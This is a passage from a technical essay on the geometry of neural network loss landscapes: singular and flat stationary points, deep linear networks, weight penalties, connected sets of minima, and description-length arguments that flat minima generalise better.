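Isolated singular points also occur in networks. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input. Peyré (2026), in *Training (very) deep ResNets*, studies a linear version that divides each correction by the number of layers. He reduces its loss to a function of one complex variable, an analysis he credits to Raphaël Barboni. With eight layers, this function has a degenerate saddle at −8, where the loss is 1, surrounded by eight minima with zero loss.

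The following loss has all these features:

L(z) = |(1 + z/8)⁸ − c|²

Here c is a complex number of absolute value 1, and each of the eight layers multiplies its input by 1 + z/8. At z = −8 every layer multiplies by zero, so the output is zero and the loss is |c|² = 1. At distance r from −8 the output has absolute value (r/8)⁸, which is tiny unless r is close to 8. At r = 4, halfway to the minima, it is 1/256, so the loss is within 0.008 of 1.

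All derivatives of the loss up to the seventh are zero at the saddle z = −8, so both Hessian eigenvalues are zero there. The only other stationary points are eight minima, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 8 around the saddle, so the saddle is isolated. Both eigenvalues are 2 at each minimum. The saddle stays isolated even if the real and imaginary parts of z are allowed to be complex, unlike the origin of (x² + y²)².

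Peyré stresses that every local minimum of this network's loss is global, but that its saddles become extremely flat as the depth grows. With L layers, the output near the saddle is the Lth power of a small number. Gradient descent that starts there hardly moves, and a plot of the loss would show a wide plateau, although the saddle is not flat by Mehta and colleagues' definition.

### Deep linear networks

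Mehta and colleagues worked mainly on deep linear networks, in which no unit applies a nonlinear function. With H hidden layers, the output is a product of weight matrices times the input, and the loss is

L = ½ Σ ‖W_{H+1} ⋯ W₂W₁xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples. The network can compute only linear functions of x, but the loss is a polynomial of degree 2H + 2 in the weights. The model y = abx is the smallest case.

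One of their examples has two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, so four weights. The five training inputs are (7, −7), (−8, 10), (3, 6), (−5, −2) and (10, 6), and the right answers are (9, 10), (9, 3), (−8, −8), (1, 9) and (10, 10). The stationary points have three components, where α is any nonzero number:

| Component | Weights into the hidden unit | Weights out of it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
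| Isolated saddle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 340.5 |
| Curve of saddles | α · (1, 9.6330) | (0.0206, −0.0180) / α | 332.9 |
| Curve of minima | α · (1, 0.0696) | (0.2664, 0.3045) / α | 320.7 |

On each curve, α cancels in the product of the two layers, so all points on the same curve compute the same function. The Hessian at the isolated saddle has eigenvalues of about ±100 and ±57, so that saddle is not singular. The curve of saddles and the curve of minima are equally flat by the definition but have different losses.

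The curves come from a symmetry. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ by AW₁ and W₂ by W₂A⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged, and the same holds at every hidden layer. This invertible linear change of the weights preserves the loss, so it maps stationary points to stationary points. If A is α times the identity matrix, the point moves as α varies, provided at least one of W₁ and W₂ is nonzero. Every stationary point with at least one nonzero weight therefore lies on a positive-dimensional component.

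That leaves only the point where all weights are zero. It may be isolated when there are two weight matrices, as in the example, but never when there are three or more. In that case, if all the matrices but one are zero, each partial derivative contains a factor of zero whatever the remaining matrix is, so planes of stationary points pass through the origin. Therefore, in a deep linear network with at least two hidden layers and no penalty, every stationary point is flat in this sense.

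The symmetry is larger with more hidden units. With two, it consists of the invertible two-by-two matrices, which form a four-dimensional family. Yang finds a four-dimensional component of minima in the eight-dimensional weight space of a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on two examples. There are also two three-dimensional components of saddles, with losses of 5.3 and 1.69, and an isolated saddle at zero with a loss of 7. The data have two principal parts, and the network reproduces both at the minima, one at each component of saddles and neither at zero. The losses of 5.3 and 1.69 each come from leaving out one part, so they add up to the loss at zero, apart from rounding.

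Yang also proposes that at a typical point of a component, the Hessian has as many zero eigenvalues as the component has dimensions. This held in the three networks for which Yang lists eigenvalues. It doesn't hold for all polynomials, since the minimum of x² + y⁴ is an isolated point, which has dimension 0, but the Hessian there has one zero eigenvalue.

### What a penalty on the weights removes

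Continuous sets of solutions cause trouble for some algorithms. Newton's method, for example, solves a linear system with the Hessian at each step, and near a singular point that system is close to having no unique solution. Mehta and colleagues therefore asked whether a small change to the loss could make all the stationary points isolated. The obvious candidate is L2 regularisation, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss.

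In the two-weight model this works. With a coefficient of 0.01 the loss is

(ab − 1)² + 0.01(a² + b²)

and the stationary points satisfy

2b(ab − 1) + 0.02a = 0

2a(ab − 1) + 0.02b = 0

Multiplying the first equation by a, the second by b and subtracting gives a² = b². Away from the origin, a = b gives a² = 0.99, while a = −b gives a² = −1.01, which has only complex solutions. The real stationary points are therefore the origin and two minima, at a = b = √0.99 ≈ 0.995 and a = b = −√0.99. At both minima, the second derivative with respect to each weight is 2 and the mixed derivative is 1.96, so the Hessian eigenvalues are 3.96 and 0.04.

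The penalty reduces the hyperbola of minima to two isolated, nonsingular points, but the loss is still almost constant along the old curve. The eigenvalue of 0.04 comes entirely from the penalty. For any coefficient μ below 1, this eigenvalue is 4μ, which goes to zero with μ. The isolated minimum near (1, 1) is therefore still wide in one direction. A tiny penalty can isolate a minimum while hardly changing how steep the loss is around it.

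In larger networks an equal penalty on all weights can leave continuous sets in place. In another of Mehta and colleagues' examples, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs learns from three examples. The inputs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the answers are (1, 1), (2, −3) and (3, 2). Let a be the weight from each input to the first hidden unit and γ the weight from each input to the second. With a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights, there are stationary points for all a and γ with

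a² + γ² = √394/56 − λ/28

and matching output weights proportional to a and γ. This is a circle. Without a penalty its radius is about 0.595, and with λ = 1 it is about 0.565. For any positive λ below √(197/2), about 9.9, the points on the circle are minima. The penalty makes the circle smaller, but the circle breaks up into isolated points at no value of λ.

This is because the penalty removes only part of the symmetry. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) studies linear networks that learn to reproduce their own input. It shows that adding an L2 penalty to both layers reduces the symmetry from all invertible matrices to the orthogonal ones, which are rotations and reflections. These leave the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the penalty is the same at points related by one of them. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same reduction at every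 hidden layer of a deep linear network. With one hidden unit, the only orthogonal matrices are the numbers 1 and −1, so the two-weight model keeps just a pair of minima. With two or more hidden units, rotations form a continuous family, and a stationary point that they move belongs to a continuous set of stationary points.

Unequal penalties break the rotations as well. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves this for a linear autoencoder with a different coefficient for each hidden unit, where only reflections remain as symmetries at the global minima. Mehta and colleagues go further and give each of the n weights its own positive coefficient:

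L(w) + ½(λ₁w₁² + … + λₙwₙ²)

Their first theorem covers dense stationary points, which are those with no weight equal to zero. For almost all choices of the coefficients, every real dense stationary point is isolated and nonsingular. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the n-dimensional space of coefficients, so coefficients drawn at random avoid them with probability one. The proof takes four steps:

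1. Write F(w, λ) for the gradient of the penalised loss and treat the coefficients as variables alongside the weights. This gives n functions of 2n variables.
2. Differentiate F with respect to the coefficients. The jth function contains the term λⱼwⱼ and no other coefficient, so the result is a diagonal matrix with entries w₁, …, wₙ. None of them is zero, so the full matrix of derivatives has the largest possible rank, n.
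3. Apply the generalised Sard theorem. If the derivative matrix has full rank wherever F = 0, then for almost every fixed λ the derivatives with respect to w alone also form a nonsingular matrix wherever F = 0. That matrix is the Hessian of the penalised loss.
4. Apply the inverse function theorem. Near a point with a nonsingular Hessian the gradient takes each value only once, so it is zero at no other point nearby.

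The theorem does not cover equal penalties. The choices with λ₁ = λ₂ = … = λₙ form a line in the space of coefficients, and a line has zero volume, so all of them can be exceptions, as in the example with the circle. Mehta and colleagues suggest setting each coefficient to λ + ρⱼ, where the ρⱼ are random numbers drawn once, which leaves λ as the only number to tune.

Step 2 fails if a weight is zero. The second theorem covers such sparse points by fixing which weights are zero and repeating the argument for the others. It shows that, for almost all coefficients, a stationary point is isolated among points with the same pattern of zeros, and that the Hessian for the nonzero weights is nonsingular. The proof leaves out directions in which a zero weight changes, yet Mehta and colleagues conclude that all stationary points become isolated.

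That conclusion is correct for real stationary points, and one more step proves it. The coefficient of a zero weight does not affect where the stationary point is, because λⱼwⱼ = 0, but it does appear on the diagonal of the full Hessian. The determinant of the full Hessian is therefore a polynomial in the coefficients of the zero weights. The term containing all of these coefficients is multiplied by the determinant for the nonzero weights, which is not zero, so the polynomial vanishes only on a set of zero volume. At the origin of the two-weight model, for example, the determinant is λ₁λ₂ − 4, which is zero only along a curve in the plane of coefficients.

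As the coefficients shrink to zero together, each stationary point of the penalised loss either approaches a stationary set of the original loss or runs off to infinity, and at least one approaches a global minimum. The ratio of the coefficients determines which minimum it approaches. In the two-weight model the limits satisfy a² = √(λ₂/λ₁). Equal coefficients lead to (1, 1), the flattest minimum on its branch, but if the coefficient for b is 10,000 times the one for a, the minimum that remains on this branch is near (10, 0.1). The remaining minimum is the one with the smallest weighted size, which can be sharp.

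### Counting the points that remain

With generic penalties the number of stationary points is finite, and Mehta and colleagues computed all of them for small networks. They started from a simpler polynomial system with known solutions, at least as many as the gradient equations can have. They then gradually changed this system into the gradient equations and followed each solution as it moved. Some solutions go to infinity, and the rest reach solutions of the gradient equations. With a random complex number in the intermediate equations, the method finds every isolated complex solution, and the real ones are the stationary points.

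For the four-weight network above, with an equal penalty of 0.01, they found 13 isolated stationary points. Five are real, of which two are global minima and three are saddles. Of the three original components, the saddle at zero remains, and each of the two curves is replaced by a pair of points that differ only by flipping the sign of every weight.

They then drew random data and random penalties between 0 and 1, with 1,000 samples for each network. The first column of the table gives the number of units in each layer. The Bézout bound, which is the product of the degrees of the equations, is an upper limit on the number of isolated solutions.

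| Layers | Training examples | Weights | Bézout bound | Complex stationary points | Most real ones in any sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–2–2 | 1 | 8 | 6,561 | 33 | 9 |
| 2–2–2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 or 20 | 8 | 6,561 | 225 | 29 |
| 3–2–3 | 5 | 12 | 531,441 | 2,537 | 73 |
| 2–2–2–2 | 1 | 12 | 244,140,625 | 641 | 65 |

The count for eight weights is the same for two examples as for 20, because adding examples changes the coefficients of the polynomials but not which terms they contain. A random polynomial loss of the same degree in eight weights would have about 199 real stationary points on average, compared with the maximum of 29 for the linear networks. In the eight-weight networks with several examples, the most common kind of stationary point was a saddle whose Hessian has two negative eigenvalues. Stronger penalties reduced the average number of real stationary points, which agrees with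 the two-weight model, where a penalty coefficient of 1 or more leaves only the origin.

Bharadwaj and Hoşten (2023), in *Complex Critical Points of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, tightened the bounds for one hidden layer and one training example. With d hidden units and p outputs, they prove that there are at most (4p)ᵈ stationary points whose first-layer weights are all nonzero. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, which fits Mehta and colleagues' finding of 33 stationary points for two, three, four, five and ten inputs. For two hidden units and two outputs the bound is 64, compared with 1,024 from a general method that accounts for the terms missing from the equations. In the two-weight model the bound is 4, exactly the number of solutions with a ≠ 0 (two real and two complex).

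They also show which weights can be zero at a stationary point when there is one training example. If one weight into a hidden unit is zero, then so are all the weights into and out of that unit. The sparse stationary points are therefore the stationary points of a smaller network with the unit removed. They have no proof for several examples, but their computations suggest similar patterns.

A penalty can also create local minima that are not global. Without a penalty, every local minimum of a deep linear network is global, as several earlier proofs show. In the network with 12 weights and five examples, Mehta and colleagues found one sample with local minima at losses of 7.13717 and 7.16775. Four minima share each loss, because reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit leaves the loss unchanged. The two losses differ by only 0.4%, but gradient descent that settles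 at the higher one will stay there. None of their 13,000 samples with one hidden layer and one example had a non-global minimum. *How regularization affects the critical points in linear networks* (2017) had already shown, for a related model, that a penalty can produce saddles where there were none.

Using a penalty to remove the continuous sets changes the loss surface in other ways, so Yang leaves it out. Stationary points of the penalised loss are also not stationary points of the training loss, apart from the origin and other special cases.

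Mehta and colleagues do not measure test loss or claim to have shown that their flat minima generalise. One sentence in their discussion seems to favour the view that flat minima generalise better, but they then argue that flat stationary points may not matter for generalisation unless they stay flat when the data change. Their results also show that, without a penalty, every stationary point of a deep linear network with at least one nonzero weight is flat by their definition. This includes both saddles and global minima, so flatness in this sense cannot separate solutions that perform well on new data from those that don't.

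## Why the minima of neural networks form connected sets

In a deep linear network, continuous sets of stationary points come from a large symmetry between neighbouring layers. A nonlinear function between the layers destroys most of this symmetry, but the minima still tend to form continuous sets for two other reasons. An overparametrised network has more weights than equations to satisfy, and a network with a spare neuron can divide the same computation among its neurons in infinitely many ways.

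### Fewer equations than weights

The counting argument comes from Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Take a network with n weights, one output and m training examples, where n is larger than m, and let the loss be the sum of squared errors. The loss is zero exactly when

f(x₁; w) = y₁, …, f(xₘ; w) = yₘ

This is a system of m equations in n unknowns. If each equation removes one dimension, the exact fits form a set of dimension n − m. The proof has three steps:

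1. Write the gradients of the m outputs with respect to the weights as the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian. If the rows are linearly independent at an exact fit, the implicit function theorem applies. Near that point, m of the weights are smooth functions of the other n − m, which can vary freely.
2. At some settings of the weights the rows may be dependent. By Sard's theorem, the lists of m outputs that the network produces at those settings have zero volume in the space of all possible lists.
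3. The list of right answers (y₁, …, yₘ) therefore almost never coincides with one of them, and if it does, an arbitrarily small change to the answers is enough to avoid this. The rows are then independent at every exact fit, and the exact fits form a smooth set of dimension n − m.

At an exact fit, the Hessian equals 2(g₁g₁ᵀ + … + gₘgₘᵀ), where gᵢ is the gradient of the ith output. A direction has zero curvature only if it is perpendicular to all m gradients. If the gradients are independent, the Hessian has m positive eigenvalues and n − m zero eigenvalues.

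In the two-weight model, n = 2 and m = 1. The Jacobian is the single row (b, a), which is zero only at the origin, where the output is 0, so 0 is the only exceptional answer. The exact fits form two lines that cross at the origin when the answer is 0, and a smooth hyperbola when it is anything else, even 0.01. A network with one input, three hidden units, one output and a constant term for each hidden and output unit has 10 weights. If it can fit four generic examples exactly, the exact fits form a six-dimensional set, and the Hessian there has four positive eigenvalues and six zero eigenvalues.

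With several outputs, each example contributes one equation per output. The Inception network that memorised random labels had 1,649,402 weights, ten outputs and 50,000 training images, which gives 500,000 equations. With squared error and smooth units, its exact fits would form a set of dimension 1,649,402 − 500,000 = 1,149,402.

Cooper's theorem requires the outputs to vary smoothly with the weights, which allows tanh units but not ReLU. It also requires that the loss can reach zero. Cross-entropy never does at finite weights, so the dimension count does not apply directly to most classifiers. The set of exact fits may also be empty. The model y = abx cannot fit the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2.1) exactly, but the count is 2 − 2 = 0 dimensions whether or not an exact fit exists. For the non-generic examples (1, 1) and (2, 2), the exact fits form the whole hyperbola ab = 1, which has one dimension,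 so the count is too low.

Cooper proves that a network can fit its training examples exactly if its last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, the inputs are distinct, and the activation function is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. In the proof, every unit in that layer receives the same weighted sum, which gives a different number for each example. With the examples ordered by this number, the jth unit's threshold lies below the jth number but above any earlier ones, so the unit responds only to the jth example and later ones. We can then choose each output weight in turn to fit the next example.

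Recent papers use the same count. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows that, for any fixed inputs, the set of exact fits has no singular points for almost every choice of target outputs. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) describes at least n − m directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss, but does not assume generic data. Without that assumption, the claim is not always true. The model (a² + b²)x with the single example x = 1, y = 0 has two weights and one equation, but its only exact fit is a = b = 0.

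### Where the set stops being smooth

Answers that come from a smaller network are not generic. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, work through a network with two exponential neurons:

f(x) = a₁ exp(w₁·x) + a₂ exp(w₂·x)

The input x and the weight vectors w₁ and w₂ have two entries each, so there are six weights. The right answers come from a single neuron, ā exp(w̄·x). The network can reproduce this function in three ways:

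- Both neurons have input weights w̄, and their output weights add up to ā. These settings form a line.
- The first neuron does all the work, while the second has output weight 0 and any input weights. These settings form a plane.
- The neurons swap roles, which gives another plane.

The line meets each plane at one point, so the set is not smooth there. The set also does not shrink as the number of examples grows, because every parameter setting in it fits any number of examples. For five generic examples, Cooper's count predicts a one-dimensional set, but the planes are still two-dimensional.

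The Hessian behaves differently on the line and on the planes. At a typical point of either plane, with at least four examples in general position, the Jacobian has rank 4, leaving two zero eigenvalues, as many as the plane has dimensions. On the line the two neurons respond identically, so the Jacobian has rank at most 3 and the Hessian has at least three zero eigenvalues, although the line has only one dimension. To see where the extra two come from, give both neurons output weight ā/2 and input weights w̄ + δ and w̄ − δ. The output becomes

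ā exp(w̄·x) cosh(δ·x) ≈ ā exp(w̄·x) (1 + ½(δ·x)²)

The error is proportional to δ², so the loss rises as δ⁴. Luo and colleagues show that gradient descent with infinitely small steps typically approaches the planes exponentially fast but the line more slowly.

They also find that, with enough examples, the exact fits that reproduce the target function separate from those that only fit the examples. For suitable inputs, four examples suffice for the planes and five for the line. All exact fits close enough to a typical point then compute the right function everywhere.

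### Duplicated and inactive neurons

The line in this example is an instance of a general construction. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, showed that a stationary point of a network with one hidden layer produces lines of stationary points in a network with one more hidden unit. This holds for any number of training examples, even if the network does not fit them exactly.

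Suppose a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v tanh(ux), has a stationary point at u = 1 and v = 2. Replace the unit by two copies with input weight 1, and divide the output weight between them as 2α and 2(1 − α). With α = 0.25, the output weights are 0.5 and 1.5, and the function is still 2 tanh(x). Let eᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example i. Since the small network was at a stationary point,

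Σ eᵢ tanh(uxᵢ) = 0 and v Σ eᵢ tanh′(uxᵢ) xᵢ = 0

In the larger network, the derivative for each output weight equals the left-hand sum, and the derivatives for the two input weights are α and 1 − α times the right-hand sum. All these derivatives are zero for every α, so varying α traces out a line of stationary points.

The points on this line all compute the same function, but some can be minima and others saddles. Move the two input weights apart, by (1 − α)t and −αt. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the loss changes by about

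½ α(1 − α) A t², where A = v Σ eᵢ tanh″(uxᵢ) xᵢ²

If A is positive, the loss rises for α between 0 and 1 and falls outside that interval. Fukumizu and Amari prove that, if the small network was at a minimum with a positive definite Hessian, the points between 0 and 1 are then local minima and the points outside are saddles. If A is negative, the points between 0 and 1 are saddles and those outside are local minima. They suggest that noisy training can drift along the minima until it reaches the saddles, which would explain long plateaus in the training loss. At an exact fit every eᵢ is zero, so A is zero, which is why the loss in the exponential example rises only with the fourth power.

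*Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends the construction to fully connected networks of any depth. Every stationary point of a narrower network reappears in the wider one with the same output function. If the wider network has K extra neurons, the point becomes a K-dimensional set of stationary points, provided that the output weights in each layer are not all zero. *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis* (2022) proves a similar result for shallower networks inside deeper ones.

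To test the effect on the Hessian, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden neurons and then split neurons to reach widths of three and four. Each split added one zero eigenvalue. In a small curve-fitting problem, the number of clearly negative eigenvalues rose from 0 to 1 to 2, so a minimum of the narrow network had become a saddle. They also trained a network with 400 hidden neurons on 1,000 MNIST digits and stopped while the loss was on a plateau. Apart from some of negligible size, its neurons formed 58 groups, each with similar input weights. A network with one neuron per group, after a few more training steps, classified about 98.5% of 10,000 test images the same way as the original.

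Spare neurons also connect minima that would otherwise be isolated. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, assume that the narrowest network that can reach zero loss has a single solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. With r hidden neurons, there are then r! isolated minima. One extra neuron joins them all. Suppose the solution needs neurons A and B, and a third neuron is idle, with output weight 0. The following moves swap A and B without changing the function:

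1. Change the idle neuron's input weights until they equal A's. Then transfer A's output weight to it gradually, which leaves A's old position idle.
2. Move B into that position in the same way.
3. Move A into the position that B has left.

The resulting set consists of 12 flat pieces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents), six with an idle neuron and six with a duplicated one. With three needed neurons and one spare, there are 60 pieces. In deeper networks, one spare neuron in every hidden layer is enough to connect the minima.

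Şimşek and colleagues prove that these pieces contain all the exact fits, but their proof covers only unlimited data and certain activation functions. Their experiment still fits the description well. They trained 50 networks with ten hidden neurons on data from a network with four, and all 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group whose output weights cancelled.

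The same splitting also creates more saddles. With few spare neurons, the sets of saddles inherited from narrower networks far outnumber the pieces that make up the global minima, and with many spare neurons the reverse holds. This fits another of their experiments, in which networks of width 5 reached a global minimum from only some of 50 random starting points, while networks of width 45 did so consistently.

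### Evidence from trained networks

The most common evidence for flat directions comes from the Hessian of a trained network. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, write it as the sum of a term built from the gradients of the outputs and a term they argue is negligible late in training. With M weights and N examples, the gradient term has at least M − N zero eigenvalues. When they trained small networks to separate 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of points, the number of large eigenvalues equalled the number of clusters.

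Cooper's count allows one positive eigenvalue per equation, which is usually far more than one per class. Sagun and colleagues explain the difference by noting that examples of the same class have similar gradients and so add few new steep directions. Many of the eigenvalues near zero may therefore be small and positive rather than exactly zero. However, *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) points out that Sagun's networks had only thousands of weights, and *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) finds signs of more than one cluster of small eigenvalues in the published plots.

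Eigenvalues describe the loss only near one point. Draxler and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, trained image networks separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and searched for paths between the solutions, starting from straight lines and bending them towards lower loss. Training and test loss stayed almost constant along the resulting paths, although the test error rate rose slightly. Garipov and colleagues also reported low-loss paths in 2018. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that the low-loss weights form one connected set. Their paths support this, but a path of nearly constant loss need not consist of stationary points.

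Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proves a version of the conjecture for very wide networks. For every c, the set of weight settings with loss at most c is connected, so a path joins any two of them without the loss exceeding c. The activation function must be piecewise linear and strictly increasing, which includes leaky ReLU but not ReLU. The loss must be convex in the outputs, as cross-entropy and squared error are. The first hidden layer needs at least twice as many neurons as there are training examples, and the later layers must get narrower.

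*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduces the required width from 2N to N + 1 for N examples. The proof again depends on a spare neuron. Among N + 1 neurons, at least one neuron's responses to the N examples are a linear combination of the others'. The other neurons' output weights can therefore be adjusted to replace its contribution, after which its input weights can change without affecting the loss.

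The minima can be disconnected when a network has only as many hidden neurons as training examples. An example is a network with two hidden neurons and two outputs, trained on two examples with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activations of the neurons on the examples form a two-by-two matrix, and an exact fit requires its determinant to be nonzero. Swapping the neurons gives another exact fit but reverses the sign of the determinant. Along any continuous path between the two fits, the determinant must therefore pass through zero, where no exact fit exists.

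For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the theorem requires a first layer of 50,001 neurons. Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, notes that practical networks are narrower, and that the set of exact fits may be disconnected under the milder conditions of the counting argument. Cooper proves that squared error has no isolated local minima if every hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples. Whether isolated saddles can exist in such networks is still open.

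Training does not necessarily move freely between connected minima. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that curvature rises along low-loss paths as they leave the trained solutions, so noisy training drifts back towards the ends even where the loss is nearly constant. In the two-weight model, for example, the loss without noise is zero everywhere on the hyperbola, but the average loss under random noise decreases along it towards (1, 1). *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) divides the same hyperbola into stretches that are stable and unstable for gradient descent.

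### What the number of flat directions leaves out

For generic data, the Hessian at every exact fit has n − m zero eigenvalues, a number fixed by the sizes of the network and the training set. Under the conditions of Cooper's theorem, the Hessian of the Inception network would have had 1,149,402 zero eigenvalues whether the network learned true or random labels. The network generalised well only with true labels, so the number of zero eigenvalues cannot distinguish solutions that generalise from those that don't.

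Comparing solutions with different training losses by their number of flat directions can be misleading. Cooper (2020) describes a continuous set of stationary points in networks with one output, at least three hidden layers, and smooth units that output 0 for input 0. At these points, all but one of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero. They therefore have more flat directions than any exact fit to two or more generic examples, even though the network gives the same output for every input.

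Solutions on one connected set can also perform differently on new data. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) reports that validation loss, the loss on held-out examples, varies along a connected valley of low training loss. Sagun and colleagues found that a small-batch and a large-batch solution of different quality lay in the same basin, with no barrier on the straight line between them. This is evidence against the picture of good and bad solutions in separate valleys, but the sides of one valley may still be steeper in some places than in others. A measure of flatness can still use the sizes of the m positive eigenvalues, the function that the network computes, or the singular places where the number of positive eigenvalues changes.

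In the example with two exponential neurons, the extra flat directions at singular places identify the solutions that generalise. With five examples, an exact fit that computes the wrong function typically has one zero eigenvalue. A typical fit on the planes has two and a fit on the line has three, and all the fits on the planes and the line compute the right function. This depends on the answers coming exactly from one neuron. After a small generic change to the answers, every remaining exact fit has a single zero eigenvalue, and near the old planes and line the extra zero eigenvalues become small but nonzero.

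## The case that flat minima generalise better

The number of zero eigenvalues cannot distinguish good solutions from bad ones, so researchers who argue that flat minima generalise better look at how much the weights can change before the loss rises. Their arguments come from information theory, guarantees for networks with noisy weights, and experiments with batch size.

### Flat minima have short descriptions

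The oldest argument uses the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of a data set is the one that, together with its errors, takes the fewest bits to describe. A network that takes few bits to describe can store little information about chance patterns in its training set.

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the right answers to the training examples do. To limit that information, they added Gaussian noise to each weight. More noise leaves less information in the weights but raises the average squared error, so they adjusted the noise level during training to find the best trade-off.

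To count this information, suppose that a sender knows the inputs and the right answers, while a receiver knows only the inputs. Instead of the answers, the sender transmits the network's weights and then its errors. The two agree in advance on a prior distribution P over the weights, which fixes a code. Training gives the sender a distribution Q of noisy weights around the solution. The sender uses some random bits to draw one setting from Q and transmits it in the code. Once the receiver has decoded the answers, they can repeat the training, work out Q and recover the random bits, so those bits don't count towards the message length. The net length of the part that describes the weights is the average over Q of log(q/p), where q and p are the densities of Q and P. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(Q‖P). It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows when the solution has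 to be more precise or lies further from the weights that are likely under the prior. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this "bits-back" scheme to work by Wallace in 1990 and uses it to interpret the cost function of a Bayesian training method as a code length.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber count the bits more directly. For a weight that lies between −30 and 30 and can shift by up to Δ without changing the outputs much, they repeatedly halve the interval, keeping the half that contains the weight and writing down one bit each time, until the whole interval lies within Δ of the weight. This takes five or six bits for Δ = 1, and 15 or 16 bits for Δ = 0.001. The total number of bits for all the weights is, apart from a constant, minus the logarithm of the volume of their box. In the two-weight model, all the boxes have equal area, so (1, 1) and (10,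 0.1) have equally long descriptions.

Their algorithm, flat minimum search, uses gradient descent to minimise

training error + λB

where B estimates the description length. For a network with one output, B is the sum of log |∂f/∂wᵢ| over all weights and training inputs, apart from a constant. Its gradient involves second derivatives, but the algorithm computes it in a time proportional to the number of weights, as in ordinary training. It adjusts λ as it goes to bring the training error down to a tolerable level. The condition that every weight contributes equally to the change in the outputs also comes from description length: among boxes of equal volume, the one that meets it has the smallest average output change, and so the shortest description.

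In their first test, a network with 20 hidden units learned from 200 noisy points to decide whether a point's first coordinate was positive. Because of the noise, no method can achieve an error rate below 9.27% on new points. Ten networks trained normally ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten with the same initial weights trained by flat minimum search ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. Flat minimum search had switched off the irrelevant input and all but one of the hidden units.

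The other comparisons used predictions of the German stock index. The score is the sum of the index changes whose direction the network predicted correctly, minus the sum of those it got wrong, as a percentage of the total. The "optimal brain surgeon" method deletes weights that have little effect on the training error.

| Prediction | Training examples | Test examples | Flat minimum search | Weight decay | Optimal brain surgeon | Ordinary training |
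|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 24 | 68 | 43.62 | 43.49 | 41.73 | 37.76 |
| Monthly | 228 | 100 | 44.40 | 40.75 | 40.43 | 41.61 |
| Weekly | 320 | 100 | 21.26 | 12.97 | 10.70 | 8.08 |

In an earlier account of the work, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported an advantage of up to 63% over the best competitor, which is about the margin in the weekly test. Flat minimum search and weight decay removed similar numbers of weights in that test (103 and 110), so pruning alone does not explain the difference. The quarterly result is much weaker, because the lead over weight decay was 0.13 points while the seven runs of flat minimum search ranged from 39.70 to 47.74. Flat minimum search also had the highest squared error on the quarterly test data, 1.162 against 0.945 for ordinary training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber consider squared error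 irrelevant here because the training targets recorded only the direction of the change.

The description-length argument assumes that real problems tend to have simple solutions, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber believe is true. They point out that if all possible target functions were equally likely, no method could expect to do better on new data than one that simply reduces the training error. They use a prior over functions instead of Hinton and van Camp's prior over weights, because a good weight prior may not exist for every architecture and training set.

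*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) applies the argument to models that combine a scientific equation, such as that of a damped pendulum, with a neural network that corrects it. The network is flexible enough to fit the data even if the pendulum's frequency is wrong. Takeishi reasons that fitting the data with a wrong frequency would require finely tuned network weights, and so a sharp minimum. He therefore searches for minima that are flat in the network's weights only. This helped to recover the scientific parameters in his experiments, but he notes that the benefit is not guaranteed without further assumptions about the data and the architecture, and that the correct parameters need not give the best predictions on new data.

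### A guarantee for networks with noisy weights

PAC-Bayes bounds turn the KL divergence into a guarantee about test loss (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before seeing the data, choose a centre w₀ and a noise level σ. The prior P is the distribution of w₀ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. After training, add noise of the same size to the trained weights w to get Q. Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and 1 and that there are m independent training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the following holds for every w:

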